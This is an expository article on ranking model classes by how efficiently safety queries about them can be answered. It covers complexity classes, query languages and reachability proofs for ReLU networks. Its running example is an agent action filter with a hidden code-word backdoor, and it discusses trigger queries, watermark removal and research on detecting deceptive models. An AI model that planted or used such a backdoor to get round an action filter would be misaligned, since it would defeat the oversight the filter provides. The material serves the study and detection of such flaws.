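# Defining interpretability by which safety questions about a model can be answered efficiently

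## What it means to define interpretability by answerable questions

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out why a model gives its outputs. People in the field have long ranked kinds of model by interpretability. They put linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and decision trees, which apply a sequence of yes/no tests to an input, near the top, and deep neural networks at the bottom. But for a long time, claims like "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks" had no formal meaning, so nobody could prove or refute them.

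*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining interpretability by how efficiently questions about a model can be answered. People who want to understand a model can usually state their questions precisely enough for an algorithm to answer. If a fast algorithm exists for one kind of model but probably doesn't for another, the first kind is more interpretable with respect to that question. The paper gives the example of a journal that lets a machine reject submissions. A rejected author might want to know the smallest change that would get the submission accepted, or which of its features guaranteed rejection regardless of everything else in it.

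The formal version treats a model as a function M: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, from n yes/no features to a yes/no output. A model class C is a family of models in one format, such as decision trees. A query Q is a precisely stated question whose input is a model and sometimes also an input to that model. Q(C) is then the problem of answering Q for any model in C. A complexity class, finally, is a set of problems that some fixed kind and amount of computation can solve. For a query Q, class C₁ is *strictly more c-interpretable* than class C₂ (the c stands for complexity) when there are complexity classes K₁ and K₂ such that

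- Q(C₁) ∈ K₁,
- Q(C₂) is hard for K₂, meaning at least as hard as everything in K₂, and
- K₁ ⊊ K₂, meaning that K₂ contains K₁ and its hardest problems lie outside K₁.

So the upper bound on the question's difficulty for C₁ is below the lower bound on its difficulty for C₂.

Classes of models are always compared on a particular query, and which class is more interpretable can change with the query. The comparison applies only to classes. A single network has no complexity in this sense, since a program could store the answer for that network. Barceló and colleagues studied queries about single decisions, but they point out that the same framework covers queries about a whole model. Many safety queries are of this kind, such as whether any allowed input yields a forbidden output.

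Later authors often drop the comparison and speak in absolute terms. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) summarises the 2020 proposal as calling a model interpretable if an algorithm can compute an explanation efficiently and uninterpretable if not, which is stronger than anything in the definition above. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, took a middle course by fixing a list of nine queries and defining the "computational intelligibility" of a model class as the set of them it can answer in polynomial time. This definition doesn't grade model classes, and two classes may simply differ in which queries they can answer. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, similarly hold that a model is not just interpretable or uninterpretable, because different models support different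 explanations and require different amounts of computation to produce them.

### A filter in three forms

A toy example makes the definitions concrete. An AI agent proposes actions on a computer, and a filter allows or blocks each one. The filter reads four bits:

- a: the user has confirmed the action
- b: the action runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage
- c: the action needs access to credentials, such as passwords
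- d: the request contains a hidden code word

It allows the action if d OR (a AND b AND NOT c). The bracketed part is a policy a designer might defend in public. d is a backdoor, because anyone who knows the code word can get any action allowed.

The most literal way to store this function is a table with one row for each possible input.

| a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | block |
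| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | block |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | allow |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | block |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | block |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | allow |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | block |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | block |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | allow |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | allow |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | block |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | allow |

A perceptron is a neural network with no hidden layers, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. It can compute the same function with the rule "allow if and only if a + b − c + 3d ≥ 2". When d = 0, the sum reaches 2 only if a and b are 1 and c is 0. When d = 1, the sum is at least 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the other bits are.

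The third form is a decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests that one follows from the root to an output:

1. Test d. If it is 1, allow; otherwise go to step 2.
2. Test a. If it is 0, block; otherwise go to step 3.
3. Test b. If it is 0, block; otherwise go to step 4.
4. Test c. If it is 1, block; otherwise allow.

### How computer scientists grade questions

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³. Running the perceptron on one input takes polynomial time because it needs one multiplication and one addition per feature. Trying every input takes exponential time, since n binary features give 2ⁿ inputs. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes/no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. A query is *tractable* for a model class if an algorithm can answer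 it in time polynomial in the size of the model's description.

*NP* contains questions of the form "is there an x such that...", where the condition on x is quick to check. "Does the filter ever allow an action that the user has not confirmed?" has this form. If the answer is yes, a single input with a = 0 and d = 1 proves it, and anyone can check that input by running the filter on it. Finding such an input may take far longer than checking it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares this to a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a lot of work to solve but only seconds to check.

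*Co-NP* contains the mirror images, "does every x satisfy...". An example is "does the filter block every unconfirmed action?" Here a "no" has a short proof, namely one counterexample, while a "yes" may have none. Another co-NP question is whether a set of features S is a *sufficient reason* for the output on an input x, meaning that the values of x on S fix the output whatever the other features are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

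∀z: f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x),

where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from z. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, the set {d} is a sufficient reason, and so is {a, b, c}.

The next level up, *Σ2*, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y...". The standard example is "Does this decision have a sufficient reason with at most k features?" For the input just given and k = 1, the answer is yes, because d alone is a sufficient reason. Unlike in NP, a proposed set S is not quick to verify, because verifying it means answering a co-NP question. Adding further alternations of "there is" and "for every" produces a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy.

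*#P* (read "sharp P") covers counting problems, such as "How many unconfirmed inputs does the filter allow?", where the answer is four out of eight. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether any such input exists, because the count shows whether the number is zero. It is probably much harder. Toda proved that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, as Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

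All of these concern yes/no unknowns or other objects with short descriptions. The *existential theory of the reals*, written ∃ℝ, covers questions about whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities, such as whether there are x and y with x² = 2 and x < y. A solution may be a number such as √2, whose decimal digits cannot be written out in full, and there is no known general way to replace it with a short certificate. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) places ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Its exact position is unknown, and *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) describes the question as wide open.

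The class ∃ℝ matters for neural networks because some questions about them treat the weights as unknowns. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that when the unknown is an input, the network multiplies it only by constants, and questions about ReLU networks (whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum) stay within the polynomial hierarchy. In a question such as "could a fault in the stored weights make the network allow an unconfirmed action?", the weights are unknown too. The network then multiplies unknowns by unknowns, and the natural complexity class for the question is ∃ℝ.

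### Reductions and small parameters

To show that a problem is hard, one translates a problem already believed hard into it. A *reduction* from A to B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would yield a fast one for A. The theory of network queries relies heavily on a reduction given by Barceló and colleagues, which translates any Boolean circuit, gate by gate, into a ReLU network. NOT x becomes max(0, 1 − x), and an AND of n inputs becomes max(0, x₁ + ... + xₙ − (n − 1)). The public part of the toy filter, a AND b AND NOT c, becomes the single unit max(0, a + b − c − 1). This reduction turns satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula can ever be true, into the question of whether a network ever outputs 1.

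A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability and the clique problem are both NP-complete. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) presents the clique problem as a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of such problems reduce to each other, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

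An NP-complete problem can still be easy when some number k is small, and parameterised complexity treats that number separately. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the input size, f may grow very fast, and the exponent c does not depend on k. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two NP-complete problems. Vertex cover is the task of finding k nodes that touch every edge of a graph. It can be solved in about 2ᵏ·|G| steps, where |G| is the size of the graph, so k = 10 takes roughly a thousand passes over the graph. Clique is the task of finding k nodes that are all joined to each other, and no known method is much better than trying every group of k nodes. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about 10²³ groups of ten.

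Clique is complete for the class W[1] under reductions that bound the new parameter by a function of the old one. A *W[1]-hard* problem is therefore at least as hard as clique, and a small k probably does not make it tractable. For queries about models, k might be the number of features in an explanation or the number of features an attacker may change. Both can be small even when the model is enormous, so it matters a lot whether a query is W[1]-hard.

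### What a hardness result does and does not rule out

Hardness describes the worst case. If a query is NP-hard for ReLU networks, then no algorithm answers it quickly for *every* ReLU network, assuming P ≠ NP, but it may still be easy to answer for a particular trained network. Wurm likewise notes that Σ2-complete problems can have easy instances. The four-bit filter is an extreme example, since anyone can settle any question about it by reading the sixteen rows of its truth table.

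The assumption that P ≠ NP is still unproved, though Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow explains that this result does not carry over to ordinary computation, and he considers P versus NP far out of reach for both people and machines. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom Basu and Sabin quote, thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

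If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and every c-interpretability ranking that separates P from NP or Σ2 would disappear. Basu and Sabin note that a proof that P = NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use, so questions about networks could remain hard to answer in practice. Treating W[1]-hard problems as intractable requires a stronger assumption, that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable, which could be false even if P ≠ NP.

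What counts as a good enough answer is also partly a choice. In *ExplAIner*, a paper on a query language for explanations, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) accept either polynomial time or a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet researchers have used such solvers successfully to explain tree-based models of moderate size. Allowing solver calls seems sensible for models of that size, but it is much less clear that it helps with a large neural network.

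### The same function with more features

With four features the choice between the table, the perceptron and the diagram hardly matters. Now suppose that the filter reads n features.

With n features, the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a billion at 30 features. Testing each of the 2ⁿ sets of features against every row finds a smallest sufficient reason in about 4ⁿ steps. That is the square of the number of rows, so the query counts as tractable for tables because tables are so big. Any comparison of model classes by running time therefore has to take model size into account, because otherwise the least compact format will look the most interpretable.

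A perceptron needs only n weights and a threshold, and its smallest sufficient reasons can be found quickly. To find one, sort the features by how strongly each supports the output, then fix just enough of the strongest that the output stays the same even when the rest take their least favourable values. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, fixing d and setting the others against it gives 0 + 0 − 1 + 3 = 2, which still meets the threshold, so d = 1 is sufficient by itself. But counting the allowed inputs is #P-complete for perceptrons in general.

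Counting is easier for decision diagrams that test no feature twice on a path than for perceptrons. Working upwards from the outputs, one gives each test the average of the shares of inputs allowed by its two branches. In the toy filter, the test on c allows 1/2 of inputs, the test on b 1/4, the test on a 1/8, and the test on d the average of 1 and 1/8, which is 9/16, or nine rows of the table. But finding a smallest sufficient reason, which is easy for a perceptron, is NP-complete for these diagrams. A designer who mainly wants to know how often the filter allows unconfirmed actions would therefore do better to keep the diagram, if its size is manageable. The perceptron is better for justifying individual decisions as briefly as possible.

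## Writing a safety question as a formal query

Before an algorithm can check a worry like "the filter might let something dangerous through", someone has to decide which inputs count, which outputs would be bad, and what else may vary besides the input. They also have to put the quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") in the right order.

In the simplest case, the model stays fixed and only the input varies. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes such a problem by a network, a condition on inputs and a condition that marks outputs as unsafe. The network passes if no input that meets the first condition produces an unsafe output. The oldest benchmark of this kind, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification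 is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) recounts that the engineers behind the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The query for this property specifies a range for each measurement and a constraint on the output.

The choice of allowed inputs can decide the answer. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should only cover inputs that the network will meet in operation, because there is no reason to require particular behaviour on others. That set usually has no precise definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training examples. For the toy filter, restricting the query to realistic inputs would hide the backdoor, because ordinary requests don't contain the code word. They all have d = 0, and on those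 inputs the filter blocks every unconfirmed action. The query can find the backdoor only if the allowed inputs include some that nobody but an attacker would send.

### A schema with two quantifiers

Wurm gives a schema that covers this kind of query and many others:

Q₁ p ∈ P  Q₂ x ∈ A : Φ(Nₚ, x)

Each Q is either ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). The variable x is an input from the allowed set A, and p is a change from a set P of possible changes. Nₚ is the network after the change, and Φ is a condition on its values that can be expressed with linear equations and inequalities. Some queries have no p. In others, p changes either the input, as a trigger does, or the network's weights.

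Wurm identifies two features that determine how hard a query is. One is how often its quantifiers alternate between ∃ and ∀. Suppose the filter has no backdoor and allows an action exactly when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and consider the three inputs that each fail exactly one of these conditions. For each input, some single change gets the action allowed (∀x ∃p). But no single change works for all three, as ∃p ∀x would require, because each input needs a different variable changed.

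Alternation between ∃ and ∀ affects how hard a query is to answer because a ReLU network's whole computation can be written as a logical formula. A unit that computes y = max(0, z) becomes "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z", and the full formula's length is roughly proportional to the network's size. By a 1985 theorem of Eduardo Sontag, the query then belongs to the level of the polynomial hierarchy that matches its quantifiers. For example, a query with ∃ followed by ∀ belongs to Σ2.

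The other feature is whether the unknown p is added to inputs or multiplies activations, the values that units pass on. If p is a change to an input x, wx becomes wx + wp, which is still linear in the unknowns. If p is an error in the weight w, wx becomes wx + px, and products of unknowns such as px lead to ∃ℝ, as explained earlier.

The perceptron version of the filter, "allow if and only if a + b − c + 3d ≥ 2", gives an example of a weight query. The query is whether an unconfirmed action can get through without the code word if each stored weight may be off by up to δ and the threshold stays exact. With a = 0 and d = 0, only b can raise the sum, and it adds at most 1 + δ. The answer is therefore no for δ = ½ but yes for δ = 1, because the weight on b can then reach 2.

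### Four worries about the filter

Write f(x) = 1 if the filter allows x and f(x) = 0 if it blocks x. Four worries about it then look like this:

1. Can one change get a blocked action allowed? The query is ∃p ∃x: f(x) = 0 and f(xₚ) = 1, where p sets one feature to a new value and xₚ is x after the change. The answer is yes, since p can set d to 1. This change even works on every blocked action.
2. Does some value of d force "allow" on everything? The query is ∃v ∀x: f(x with d = v) = 1. The answer is yes, with v = 1.
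3. Is the output independent of d? The query is ∀x ∀x′: if x and x′ agree on a, b and c, then f(x) = f(x′). The answer is no. With a = b = c = 0, the filter blocks the action when d = 0 and allows it when d = 1.
4. Does access to credentials ever help? The query is ∃x with c = 0: f(x) = 0 and f(x with c = 1) = 1. The answer is no, because c has weight −1 in the perceptron, so raising it can only lower the sum.

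A filter that allowed everything would also get a "yes" to the second query, so a sensible version adds that the filter blocks something when d has its other value. The person asking must also know where to look for the trigger. The query can't be used to distinguish a backdoor from an emergency override that the designers added on purpose, because both would give the same function. They differ in who knows the code word and whether those people should know it.

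### A catalogue of queries

The table follows Wurm's definitions. A is a set of inputs, B is a set of outputs, class(x) is the output the network scores highest, and W is a set of possible weights.

| Query | Condition | What a "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | ∃x ∈ A: N(x) ∈ B | Some allowed input gives an output in B |
| Interval property | ∀x ∈ A: N(x) ∈ B | Every allowed input gives an output in B |
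| Equivalence | ∀x: N(x) = N′(x) | Two networks compute the same function |
| Non-interference | ∀x, x′ with the same public features: N(x) = N(x′) | The secret features do not affect the output |
| Monotonicity | ∀x, x′ ∈ A, where x′ is x with feature i raised: N(x) ≤ N(x′) | Raising feature i never lowers the output |
| Counterfactual fairness | ∀x ∈ A: class(x) = class(x with a protected feature switched) | Switching that feature never changes the decision |
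| Inversion | ∀x, x′ ∈ A with outputs in B: x and x′ are within δ | An output in B nearly gives away the input |
| Trigger | ∃t ∀x ∈ A: class(x with t written over part of it) = j | One patch forces decision j on every input |
| Universal vulnerability | ∀x ∈ A ∃t of size at most ε: class(x + t) ≠ class(x) | A small change can flip any decision |
| Output indistinguishability | ∀x ∈ A₁ ∃x′ ∈ A₂: N(x) and N(x′) are within δ, and the same with A₁ and A₂ exchanged | Outputs barely show which group an input came from |
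| Weight fault | ∃w ∈ W ∃x ∈ A: N with weights w gives an output in B | Some fault can lead to an output in B |
| Weight safety | ∀w ∈ W ∀x ∈ A: N with weights w gives an output in B | No fault can lead to an output outside B |
| Repair | ∃w ∈ W, changing at most k weights, ∀x ∈ A: N with weights w gives an output in B | A small patch fixes the network |
| Watermark removal | ∃N′ of limited size ∀x ∈ A: N′(x) = N(x), and N′ fails on some key input | A thief can copy the network without the owner's mark |

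Worry 2 about the filter is a trigger query, and worry 3 is a non-interference query. Worry 4 concerns monotonicity in the opposite direction, since the goal is to find a case in which raising c raises the output. Wurm notes that regulators require monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

Exact non-interference is easy to write as a query, but Wurm calls it the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will depend on it at least slightly, and the network will fail the query by a margin too small to matter. Wurm replaces it with output indistinguishability, which has an extra alternation of quantifiers. A simpler way to add a tolerance is to require that N(x) and N(x′) differ by at most δ whenever x and x′ agree on the public features. This version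 has only universal quantifiers, and it seems closer to what most people mean when they say that a secret should hardly affect the output. Output indistinguishability compares two whole groups of inputs, so it suits questions such as whether outputs reveal who was in the training data.

### Languages for asking new questions

No fixed list will contain every question someone might want to ask. A declarative query language lets users state what they want to know and leaves the search for an answer to a general program, as SQL does for databases. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez et al., 2021) proposed such a language, called FOIL, for models with yes/no features.

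FOIL works with partial inputs, in which the symbol ⊥ marks a feature left open. For the filter, (0, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) stands for all unconfirmed actions. The language has two basic predicates. POS(x) is true if x is a complete input and the model accepts it. x ⊆ y is true if y can be obtained from x by filling in open features. Users combine these predicates with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". "Does the filter ever allow an unconfirmed action?" becomes

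∃x (POS(x) ∧ (0, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x).

The basic predicates can be used to define others, such as ALLPOS(x), which is true if the model accepts every completion of x. ALLPOS((⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 1)) then means that the code word always works. FOIL can also express sufficient reasons and whether a model is biased, meaning that it gives different outputs for some pair of inputs that differ only in protected features. If d is the protected feature, asking whether the model is biased is the same as asking about worry 3.

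The variables in a FOIL formula range over all 3ⁿ partial inputs. The filter has only 81, but no program can try them all when n is large. On a decision tree, however, an algorithm can evaluate a formula in polynomial time if the formula uses only the two basic predicates and one kind of quantifier. Arenas and colleagues tested a prototype for such formulas on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features, and no query took longer than 2.5 seconds.

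Other FOIL queries are NP-hard even on decision trees. One is whether a partial input can be completed to a stable input that the model accepts, where an input is stable if changing any one feature leaves the output the same. The filter has only one stable allowed input, a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, for which the public policy and the backdoor would each be enough on their own. Finding an accepted input in a tree only requires finding a leaf marked "allow", but finding a stable one requires considering n single-feature changes. These may lead to n different leaves, and the same input has to meet the requirements of all of them.

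In *ExplAIner* (2026), Arenas and colleagues proved two further limits of FOIL. First, no FOIL formula can express "this is a smallest sufficient reason", because FOIL formulas can express that one set of features contains another but cannot compare their sizes. The proof uses a tree that accepts an input if the features in a first block are all 1 or those in a second block are all 1. On the all-ones input, each block is a sufficient reason. Both are smallest if the blocks have equal size, but only the first is if the second block has one more feature. Any given FOIL formula has the same truth value in these two cases once the blocks are large enough. Second, some FOIL formulas are very hard to evaluate even on decision trees. Whichever level of the polynomial hierarchy one picks, evaluating at least one fixed formula is hard for that level.

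The new language, ExplAIner, adds a predicate that compares how many features two partial inputs fill in, which makes smallest sufficient reasons expressible. It also restricts the quantifiers. "There is" may range over all partial inputs, but inside such a formula "for every" may only range over single feature values, of which there are 2n. Users can then join the resulting formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The built-in predicates ALLPOS and ALLNEG (the model rejects every completion) supply the other universal statements that explanations need. For example,

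∃y (SINGLE(y) ∧ ALLPOS(y)),

where SINGLE(y) means that y fills in exactly one feature, asks whether any one feature value forces "allow". It finds the backdoor in the filter without being told to look at d.

If an algorithm can check ALLPOS and ALLNEG in polynomial time, a program can evaluate any fixed ExplAIner formula with a number of SAT solver calls that does not depend on the model's size. Decision trees meet this condition. For ReLU networks, ALLPOS is a hard co-NP question, so the guarantee does not cover them.

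Some query languages are designed for networks and can refer to individual units and weights. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) describes FO(SUM), which is first-order logic with sums over weights. FO(SUM) can define the "useless" connections for a given input, which could be deleted without changing the output. A fixed FO(SUM) query can be evaluated well within polynomial time. But safety queries are usually about the function a network computes, and many different networks compute the same function. Grohe reports that if depth is unlimited, the only FO(SUM) queries that depend on the function alone are trivial ones, with the same answer for every network. FO(SUM) can only describe local structure, and any connection can be stretched into a long chain without changing the function.

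FO(SUM) can express much more when the number of layers is fixed. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can then express every query that uses only linear arithmetic and treats the network as a black box. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) adds recursion to handle networks of any depth. But these results assume a fixed number of inputs, so they don't guarantee fast answers for models with thousands of inputs.

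Verification tools accept more limited languages. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the standard format, VNN-LIB, can refer to only one network at a time and cannot refer to hidden units. To check non-interference, a user first has to combine two copies of the network into one that runs both inputs side by side.

### Worries without an agreed formula

In the examples so far, someone could say in advance which outputs were bad, but there is no agreed formula for "this output is harmful" or "the model is deceptive". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must slow down at stop signs. A formula for this property would have to describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. Anyone who could write that formula could use it to detect stop signs without machine learning. Similarly, a formula that picked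 out exactly the harmful texts would be a perfect content filter.

Deception is harder still to specify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Whether a model does this depends on its beliefs and goals as well as its outputs. One of the paper's examples is a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. A trigger query could detect this behaviour, but Smith and colleagues think the model is probably just carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

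When a worry is hard to define, researchers can study a proxy that is easier to define. Some study lying instead of deception, where lying means stating something the model believes to be false. This leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and it still requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can apparently change a model's beliefs, so a model can give two contradictory answers without lying. Researchers can also look for deceptive plans in the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for the models of 2025 but doubt that it will be a complete solution for later ones.

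Smith and colleagues also suggest comparing closely related situations. A strategic deceiver should change its tactics when the listener is clearly sceptical, whereas a trained reflex probably would not. This has the form of a non-interference query, with the listener's beliefs as the secret feature. However, it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in what the listener believes, and there is no formula for that either.

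A second approach is to make another model part of the specification. Xie and colleagues train a separate network g to recognise stop signs. The property then becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate", where f is the network that drives the car. Existing verifiers can handle this, and the same method could use a classifier to define harmful text. But if g misses a certain kind of stop sign, the car may drive past it even when the property has been proved. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. A search for counterexamples may also find inputs that fool g but show nothing wrong with f.

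The third approach is to ask about the model's internal variables. Suppose researchers had found a direction in a network's activations that represents "this statement is false". They could ask whether any allowed input makes the network assert a statement while the activation along that direction is high. Wurm's formula for a ReLU network already includes the values of its hidden units, so a condition on internal variables is no harder to write than one on outputs.

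The hard part is showing that the variable means what its label suggests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, researchers can read refusal off them, but the model may not use them to decide whether to refuse. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect under the conditions tested. Even then, Joshi and colleagues warn, researchers have not shown that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). This is a serious problem for formal queries because they cover every allowed input, while the evidence for a label comes from a sample of prompts. A verifier could report that the "false statement" variable is never high when the network asserts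 something, and the network might still lie on unusual inputs where falsehood is represented elsewhere in its activations.

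## Checking that no input produces a forbidden output

The first query in the catalogue, reachability, is whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. This section assumes that linear inequalities define the sets of allowed inputs and forbidden outputs, as in the ACAS Xu properties. Reachability is then NP-complete for ReLU networks, so checking that no allowed input produces a forbidden output is co-NP-complete.

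Katz and co-authors stated this result in 2017 in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

### Membership: guess the active units

Katz and co-authors used an input that produces a forbidden output as the certificate for a "yes" answer. But inputs are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, and their proof did not bound how many digits the certificate needs.

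Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, with one bit for each ReLU unit. The bit records whether the unit is active (it passes on its weighted sum) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once these bits are fixed, the network computes a linear function, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Guess one bit per ReLU unit.
2. For each unit with weighted sum z and output y, write z ≥ 0 and y = z if the guess is "active", and z ≤ 0 and y = 0 if it is "inactive".
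3. Add the inequalities for allowed inputs and forbidden outputs.
4. Check whether all these constraints have a common solution. This is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

Any solution contains an allowed input with a forbidden output. Conversely, if such an input exists, the bits that describe which units it activates pass the check.

For example, the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe a small network with three ReLU units, max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). Its output is the first plus the second minus the third. Suppose both inputs must be at most 4 and outputs of 5 or more are forbidden. In the activation pattern where the first two units are active and the third is inactive, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 4. The other seven patterns cannot produce a forbidden output either, because the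 network always outputs the larger of its two inputs. If outputs of 3 or more were forbidden, the first pattern would be a valid certificate, since x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 gives an output of 3.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that a solvable linear program always has a solution with polynomially many digits. So if a counterexample exists, a short one does too, although the proof must first fix which units are active. The difficulty comes from the number of possible activation patterns, which is 2ᵏ for a network with k ReLU units. If k is bounded, reachability therefore takes polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

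### Hardness: encode a formula

The hardness proof starts from 3-CNF formulas. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause is an OR of three literals (variables or negated variables). Satisfiability is NP-complete even for these formulas, and an existing reduction by Barceló and colleagues turns a formula into a ReLU network.

That reduction assumes that every input is 0 or 1, though, and here inputs can be any real numbers. Take four clauses over two variables (two literals per clause are enough for the example):

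- u OR v
- u OR NOT v
- NOT u OR v
- NOT u OR NOT v

The formula with clauses (u OR v), (u OR NOT v), (NOT u OR v) and (NOT u OR NOT v) is unsatisfiable, because every true-or-false assignment to u and v violates exactly one clause. Suppose a network represented the literal u by the value u, NOT u by 1 − u, and each clause by the sum of its literals' values, capped at 1. At u = v = ½, every clause would have the value ½ + ½ = 1, so the network would wrongly output 1, meaning true, for all four clauses.

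Wurm avoids this by clamping the literals. Write u⁺ for the value of the literal u, and u⁻ for the value of NOT u:

u⁺ = 2·max(0, u − ½) − 2·max(0, u − 1)

u⁻ = 2·max(0, ½ − u) − 2·max(0, −u)

The values u⁺ and u⁻ both lie between 0 and 1, and at most one of them is above zero, because u⁺ is positive only if u > ½ and u⁻ only if u < ½. If s is the sum of the values of a clause's literals, the clause's value is max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which is s capped at 1. The network outputs the sum of all clause values.

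| u | v | u OR v | u OR NOT v | NOT u OR v | NOT u OR NOT v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No real input gives an output above 3. Rounding each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise gives an assignment that violates one of the four clauses. Both literals in that clause are false after rounding, so both also had the value 0 before rounding, and the clause contributes nothing. The other three clauses contribute at most 1 each.

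The same argument works for any formula with m clauses. The output never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies, so it can reach m only if the formula is satisfiable, and a satisfying assignment gives exactly m. For example, removing the clause NOT u OR NOT v leaves three clauses, and the input u = v = 1 satisfies all three, giving an output of 3. With n variables, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 units besides its inputs, or 17 in the four-clause example, and a program can write it down in linear time.

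A safety query could concern a filter that reads extra features and allows an unconfirmed action whenever this output equals m. An inspector could read the formula off the weights, but to find out whether any input gets an unconfirmed action through, they would have to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

Katz and co-authors dealt with non-Boolean inputs differently, by adding a small subnetwork to each input that was supposed to detect any value not close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this subnetwork accepted every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the query requires this output to be zero. Katz and co-authors also repaired this half of the proof in an extended version of their paper, but the gap in the membership half remained.

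Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions.

### Rounded arithmetic, narrow networks and loops

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Alsmann and colleagues proved that with linear specifications, reachability is also NP-complete in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. Membership in NP is even easier to prove there, because an input has a limited number of bits and can itself serve as the certificate.

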